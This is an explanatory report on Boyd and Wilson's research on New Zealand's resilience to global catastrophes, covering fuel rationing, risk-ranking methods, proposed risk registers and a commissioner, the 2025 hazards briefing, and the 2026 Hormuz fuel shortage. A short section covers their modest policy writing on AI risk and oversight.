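The 2022 study left open how the failure of one sector would affect the others, so Boyd and Wilson set up NZCat to find out. The project began with help from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The team used interviews and a survey to gather information that was not in any public dataset. Boyd and Wilson later wrote that the main danger to New Zealand from a northern hemisphere nuclear war is a long breakdown in trade that cuts off industrial inputs such as fuel for farm machinery, together with a nuclear winter that lowers yields.

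New Zealand uses about 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year, or roughly 10 million litres a day, so a 21-day stock is about 213 million litres. If people kept using diesel at the normal rate after the last tanker arrived, the stock would run out in three weeks, perhaps before anyone knew whether another ship was coming.

Rationing would make the diesel last longer. Suppose that growing and distributing food takes a tenth of normal diesel use, a round number chosen only for illustration. If the government reserved all the diesel for food, a stock that would last 21 days at the normal rate of use would last 210. If food took a fifth of normal use, the stock would last 105 days.

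If rationing started a week late, ordinary use would burn about 71 million litres, a third of the stock and enough for 70 days of food production at the one-tenth rate. A rationing plan is therefore most useful if it exists before the crisis and includes a list of who gets fuel and a way to enforce it. The government would also have to decide which uses to stop, though some uses outside farming, such as repairing power lines, also keep farms running.

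Even 210 days is less than one farming year, and a nuclear winter could last for several. Rationing gives the country time to start making fuel, but it can't replace imports indefinitely. The pair therefore recommend holding minimum reserves for farming and transport, and building the capacity to produce biofuel from local materials such as canola, tallow and wood. A biofuel plant not yet built when the tankers stop would need imported parts.

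The same reasoning applies to other imports. The team studied acute-care medicines and found that New Zealand would probably struggle to supply most of the common ones if a catastrophe seriously reduced trade, according to a University of Otago media release that Adapt Research republished in 2025.

### A small amount of work on AI

Boyd and Wilson wrote two articles, in 2017 and 2020, for the New Zealand public policy journal Policy Quarterly on how the country should respond to rapid progress in AI. In the 2020 article they called for a dedicated policy capacity to follow the research and work out what it meant for New Zealand. In their 2018 article on existential risks, they listed superintelligent AI alongside nuclear war, engineered pathogens and asteroids, but their argument was about future lives in general.

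By 2025 Boyd and Wilson had included AI in a table of 14 global stresses, adapted from a list by the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The dangers they listed for AI were sudden failures in connected systems such as electricity and finance, people losing the capacity to make their own decisions, and lasting changes to society such as mass surveillance. They suggested safety research, rules for AI, human oversight with "kill switches" for critical systems, and modular infrastructure so that one failure doesn't bring down everything. They also wanted New Zealand to develop its own technology and use AI to help solve complex problems. They described the whole table as illustrative, and in the AI entry they didn't estimate how likely any of these failures is.

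Work on AI is a small share of Boyd and Wilson's output. Of ten posts that Adapt Research listed from 2025 and early 2026, none had AI as its main subject. In their recent pandemic work, they mention AI mainly because it could make pathogens easier to engineer.

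## Has the work changed what New Zealand governments do?

Boyd and Wilson have often been right about dangers early, and since 2025 there have been signs that officials are listening to them. Evidence that they caused a government decision is much harder to find.

### Did they shape the Covid-19 response?

North & South introduced its 2021 interview with Boyd by suggesting that his school of thought "may have shaped New Zealand's radical response to the pandemic". Its main support for this was that Boyd had worked repeatedly with Wilson and Michael Baker.

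Boyd's answers are better evidence of foresight than of influence. He recalled that he and his colleagues had worked out what a government would have to do if it closed the border: protect decision-makers from lawsuits by the tourism industry and by people wanting to come home, keep cargo moving while police and soldiers managed ships' crews, and compensate the industries that suffered. The interviewer replied that all of this had happened in one way or another. But the small audience at the Rotorua conference told the team they hoped it would never come to that, and the plans did not include managed isolation.

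A government could have arrived at the same measures without reading the study, since the need for cargo and the supply of empty hotels soon become obvious once a border closes. If the study had an effect, it was probably through Baker and Wilson, who had already thought through the case for closure when they became prominent in 2020. Even then, it would have influenced two influential people, not necessarily Cabinet. A Cabinet paper or official advice that cited the study would be much stronger evidence, but neither the magazine nor Boyd pointed to any.

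In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Boyd and Wilson (2026) wrote that their border research "proved useful when the pandemic hit", but did not say to whom. They added that research remains marginal unless something connects it to government decisions.

### What they want the government to set up

Most of their proposals aim to make that connection. The earliest concerns the national risk assessment, a government's ranked list of the main dangers to the country. In a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, which Boyd and Wilson summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, they ranked six hypothetical risks by expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). They varied four assumptions: whether to plan for a challenging scenario or the worst case, whether to look one year or 50 years ahead, whether to discount future harm by 3% a year or not at all, and which decision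 rule to apply. The order of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses. A published ranking therefore means little unless officials also publish the assumptions, and Boyd and Wilson want the public to debate those first.

They also object to the coloured grids that many governments use to plot likelihood against impact. Two of the invented risks were close together in the high-priority corner of such a grid, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of the other. Boyd and Wilson would replace the grid with a ranking by expected harm.

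In the paper, Boyd and Wilson also criticise governments for leaving out global catastrophic risks. The five national risk assessments they examined included few, if any. Norway's had one sentence on how a large eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, and nothing on how that would affect the rest of the world. They estimate that several existential risks each have a higher expected annual toll than all the usual natural hazards combined.

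They admit that the probabilities behind this are highly uncertain, but reply that the same is true of risks already on the lists. For example, Swiss officials put the yearly chance of an extreme solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The reply is only partly convincing, because scientists can check solar storm estimates against traces in tree rings but have no such record for an engineered pandemic that kills everyone.

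By 2026 the pair wanted to go beyond a list of hazards. They proposed a National Vulnerability Register, which would list the weak points of the country's critical systems, regardless of what might cause them to fail. War, a solar storm or a pandemic could each cut off fuel, for example, and much of the preparation for a fuel shortage is the same.

This approach can also change whether a measure looks worth its cost. Suppose a fuel reserve costs NZ$20 million a year and would avert NZ$1 billion of harm if imports stopped. If war, a solar storm and a pandemic each have a 1% chance per year of stopping imports, the reserve is worth NZ$10 million a year against any one of them, so it would fail each of three separate assessments. Against all three together, it is worth about NZ$30 million a year.

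They also want a National Mitigation Register, a list of possible remedies and their costs, so that people can compare options such as a biofuel plant and a coastal ship. Businesses, charities and individuals would contribute material, and large language models would help condense it. Boyd and Wilson complain that infrastructure lobbyists now often make the most detailed submissions on resilience, but lobbyists could fill an open register just as easily. Boyd and Wilson also have a stake in the register, since they name their own NZCat project among the groups with analyses ready to include.

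The remaining proposal is for a Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk, who would answer to Parliament rather than to ministers. Boyd and Wilson (2021) had earlier argued for a body that would look ahead, coordinate the work of other agencies and stay out of party politics, and had set out several forms it could take. Their main reason is that elections are held every few years, while a catastrophe may not happen for decades. They also think that after a crisis ministers ask whether the country coped, when they should ask what would have overwhelmed the response, such as a far deadlier virus. A commissioner would keep asking the second question. The commissioner they describe would oversee, scrutinise and assess, and so could embarrass a government into preparing but couldn't make it spend anything.

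### The hazards briefing, from draft to Parliament

Every three years, New Zealand's public agencies must produce a long-term insights briefing, a report on future trends and risks. In August 2025 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Ministry for the Environment released a draft on natural and other hazards, *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards*. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd wrote in *New government document on hazards* that the draft omitted catastrophes caused by AI, nuclear war and the winter that could follow, volcanic winter, and extreme engineered pandemics.

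Boyd and Wilson also made a submission, and they developed the criticism in Policy Quarterly. They contrasted New Zealand with the United Kingdom, which publishes a detailed risk register, and the United States, which passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022. They also wanted "Plan B" systems that could supply a bare minimum of water, food and energy when the main systems failed.

The agencies published the final version in November 2025. Parliament's Environment Committee examined it in February 2026, according to DPMC. Several of the changes match what the pair had asked for.

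| Subject | August 2025 draft | November 2025 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic winter | Local volcanoes only | A passage on the 1815 Tambora eruption and its effects on world food and trade |
| Sources of resilience | Almost entirely about risks, despite the section's title | A section on institutions, science, cooperation, trust and geography |
| Backup systems | Mainly batteries for electricity | Also food production, local energy and shipping |
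| National risk register | Mentioned | An annex with short descriptions of 25 risks |
| Public decisions on risk | Little | Auckland's citizens' assembly on water as a model |
| Nuclear war | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The submission could have led to these changes. The Policy Quarterly article came out too late, in the same month as the final version. The best clue is a sentence in which DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment suggested backup infrastructure such as "distributed food production, local energy generation and resilient inter-island shipping". Boyd and Wilson's article lists nearly the same things in the same order. They made the same case in the article and the submission within a few months, so officials may well have taken the idea from the submission.

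There is no direct proof that the work influenced the briefing. None of the briefing's 89 endnotes cites Boyd or Wilson, and its source for Tambora is a geology paper by other researchers. The agencies' chief executives thanked everyone who had given feedback without naming anyone.

In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (April 2026), Boyd and Wilson credited officials with a substantially better final version, but pointed out that the annex has no likelihoods, worked scenarios or current plans. The annex also repeats descriptions that were already on DPMC's website, so it told the public little that was new.

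They also complained that liquid fuel gets only a single phrase. This is accurate, although the annex has a separate entry for major trade disruption, which covers critical imports and names armed conflict as a possible cause. The armed conflict entry deals mainly with wars to which New Zealand commits its own forces, so a nuclear war between other countries, the case that most worries Boyd and Wilson, could appear only indirectly.

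The change closest to a decision is in a long-term insights briefing. Officials listed planning for catastrophic risks as one of three priorities for the government's following year, which they had not done in the draft. But they also use "catastrophic" for local disasters such as a great earthquake, so the plans may have nothing to do with global risks. The briefing is also not government policy, and ministers can ignore it.

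### The government's reasons

Officials explained in the briefing why they had kept to familiar dangers. The national register contains 14 hazards and 11 security threats, such as terrorism and cyberattack. Another briefing had covered the threats in 2023. Officials chose six of the hazards that could be catastrophic or that happen so often that the damage mounts up: pandemics, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic activity, severe weather and space weather. Natural hazards had affected more than half of New Zealanders in the previous three years. Officials also stressed that money spent on resilience cannot be spent on other national goals.

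These are sensible reasons, and a government that prepared for nuclear winter while neglecting floods would deserve criticism. But officials' own figures partly support Boyd and Wilson. They estimate that eruptions on the scale of Tambora happen once or twice in a thousand years, which is a 10–18% chance per century. They put the chance that the Wellington Fault will rupture near the capital at 11% over the same period. An eruption overseas might do New Zealand less harm than an earthquake under Wellington, so the two needn't have equal priority, but it is odd to call the chance of the eruption "very small".

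The ranking that the pair recommend would also distinguish between hazards that the briefing covers at similar length. Officials expect a highly infectious and deadly pandemic about once in 200 years, with 375,000 to 450,000 deaths if nobody does anything to limit it. That averages roughly 1,900 to 2,250 deaths a year. A tsunami that kills 33,000 people once in 500 years averages 66 deaths a year. Border closures and vaccines would reduce the difference, but readers have to calculate the averages to see it.

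Boyd and Wilson say that a fuller national risk assessment exists but is classified. Officials gave no reason for the secrecy in the briefing. An obvious reason would be that a detailed account of weak points in power or communications networks would help an attacker. That would justify withholding some details, though Britain publishes a good deal. Boyd and Wilson blame the secrecy on an "institutional aversion to 'scaring the public'". Officials argued in the briefing that leaving hazard information off property files doesn't remove the danger and only delays a response, and the same reasoning applies to a country.

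The public seems willing to hear more about hazards. DPMC commissioned Ipsos' *2026 National Risks Public Survey*, a poll of 1,000 people in February and March 2026. Only 35% agreed that government agencies share enough information about significant hazards, and 66% wanted more.

### The fuel crisis

Fuel is the clearest case of Boyd and Wilson being right early. In the 2023 NZCat report, they and their colleagues ranked an updated national fuel plan as the second most critical action for the country, after a risk assessment that included global catastrophes. The plan would set out how much fuel each critical sector needs and how to supply it.

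The government also saw the danger. According to Boyd and Wilson, in July 2025 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade modelled a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. That year the government also commissioned a fuel security study and consulted on a plan, on which Adapt Research made a submission. In their analysis of the study, Boyd and Wilson estimated that stocks in the country could last about 160 days in a catastrophe if only essential services got fuel, and they thought the study obscured this result. The government published its Fuel Security Plan in November 2025.

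On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran, and the conflict soon closed the Strait of Hormuz. The refineries in South Korea and Singapore that supply New Zealand depend on crude oil shipped through the strait. Within days petrol reached NZ$3 a litre and filling stations began to run out of fuel.

Boyd and Wilson listed four things the government did only after the crisis began. It worked out how much fuel essential services use, ranked the critical users named in its plan, told the public about the risk, and asked for help finding solutions, partly through a tip line. They also said it had lacked an agreed rationing scheme and thresholds for when to act. In a May statement from their charity, published by Scoop as *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd called this an institutional failure and "not a failure of foresight".

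This is the critics' account, and ministers might dispute parts of it. Three months was too short to build a biofuel plant or new storage tanks, but officials could have done the desk work of counting litres and ranking users at any time after the 2023 report.

The government eventually produced a fuel plan, as the NZCat team had urged, but that doesn't prove the team caused it. In the hazards briefing, officials drew their lessons about supply chains from Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and the blockage of the Suez Canal. By Boyd and Wilson's account, the plan also came without the measurement of critical needs that they had most wanted.

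The crisis strengthens the case for a vulnerability register. The NZCat team had studied fuel mainly because of the risk of nuclear war, but the shortage came from a conventional conflict on the other side of the world. Anyone who had prepared for the loss of fuel, whatever the cause, would have been better off.

### Voters and parties

In the May statement, Wilson said that New Zealand had the geography and ingenuity to build resilience but had lacked the political will. Public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults, weighted to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. In the survey, 66% supported specific government plans for risks such as nuclear war, and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency. Between 8% and 15% were opposed,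 and about 25% were unsure or ambivalent.

Support differed little between left and right, and trust in scientists was its best predictor. Boyd and Wilson's slightly lower figures in Policy Quarterly were for institutional reforms, so they probably leave out the question about plans. The majorities were comfortable, but a plan is easier to support when its cost isn't mentioned. Kerr and colleagues suggested that some of the undecided had more immediate worries or knew little about the risks, and recommended citizens' assemblies to find out more.

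In September 2025 Adapt Research gave an invited talk to Canterbury's regional council in support of a food resilience strategy, and councillors asked questions afterwards.

The five parties in Parliament had shown less interest. Before the 2023 election, the Public Health Communication Centre, which Wilson co-directs, asked them about long-term thinking and catastrophic risk. In Scoop's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*, Wilson judged that their answers showed too little concern. In April 2026 he and Boyd told voters that a commissioner was a reform "worth demanding" in an election year, and Boyd was still calling for one in May. It is not clear whether any party took up the idea before the 2026 election.
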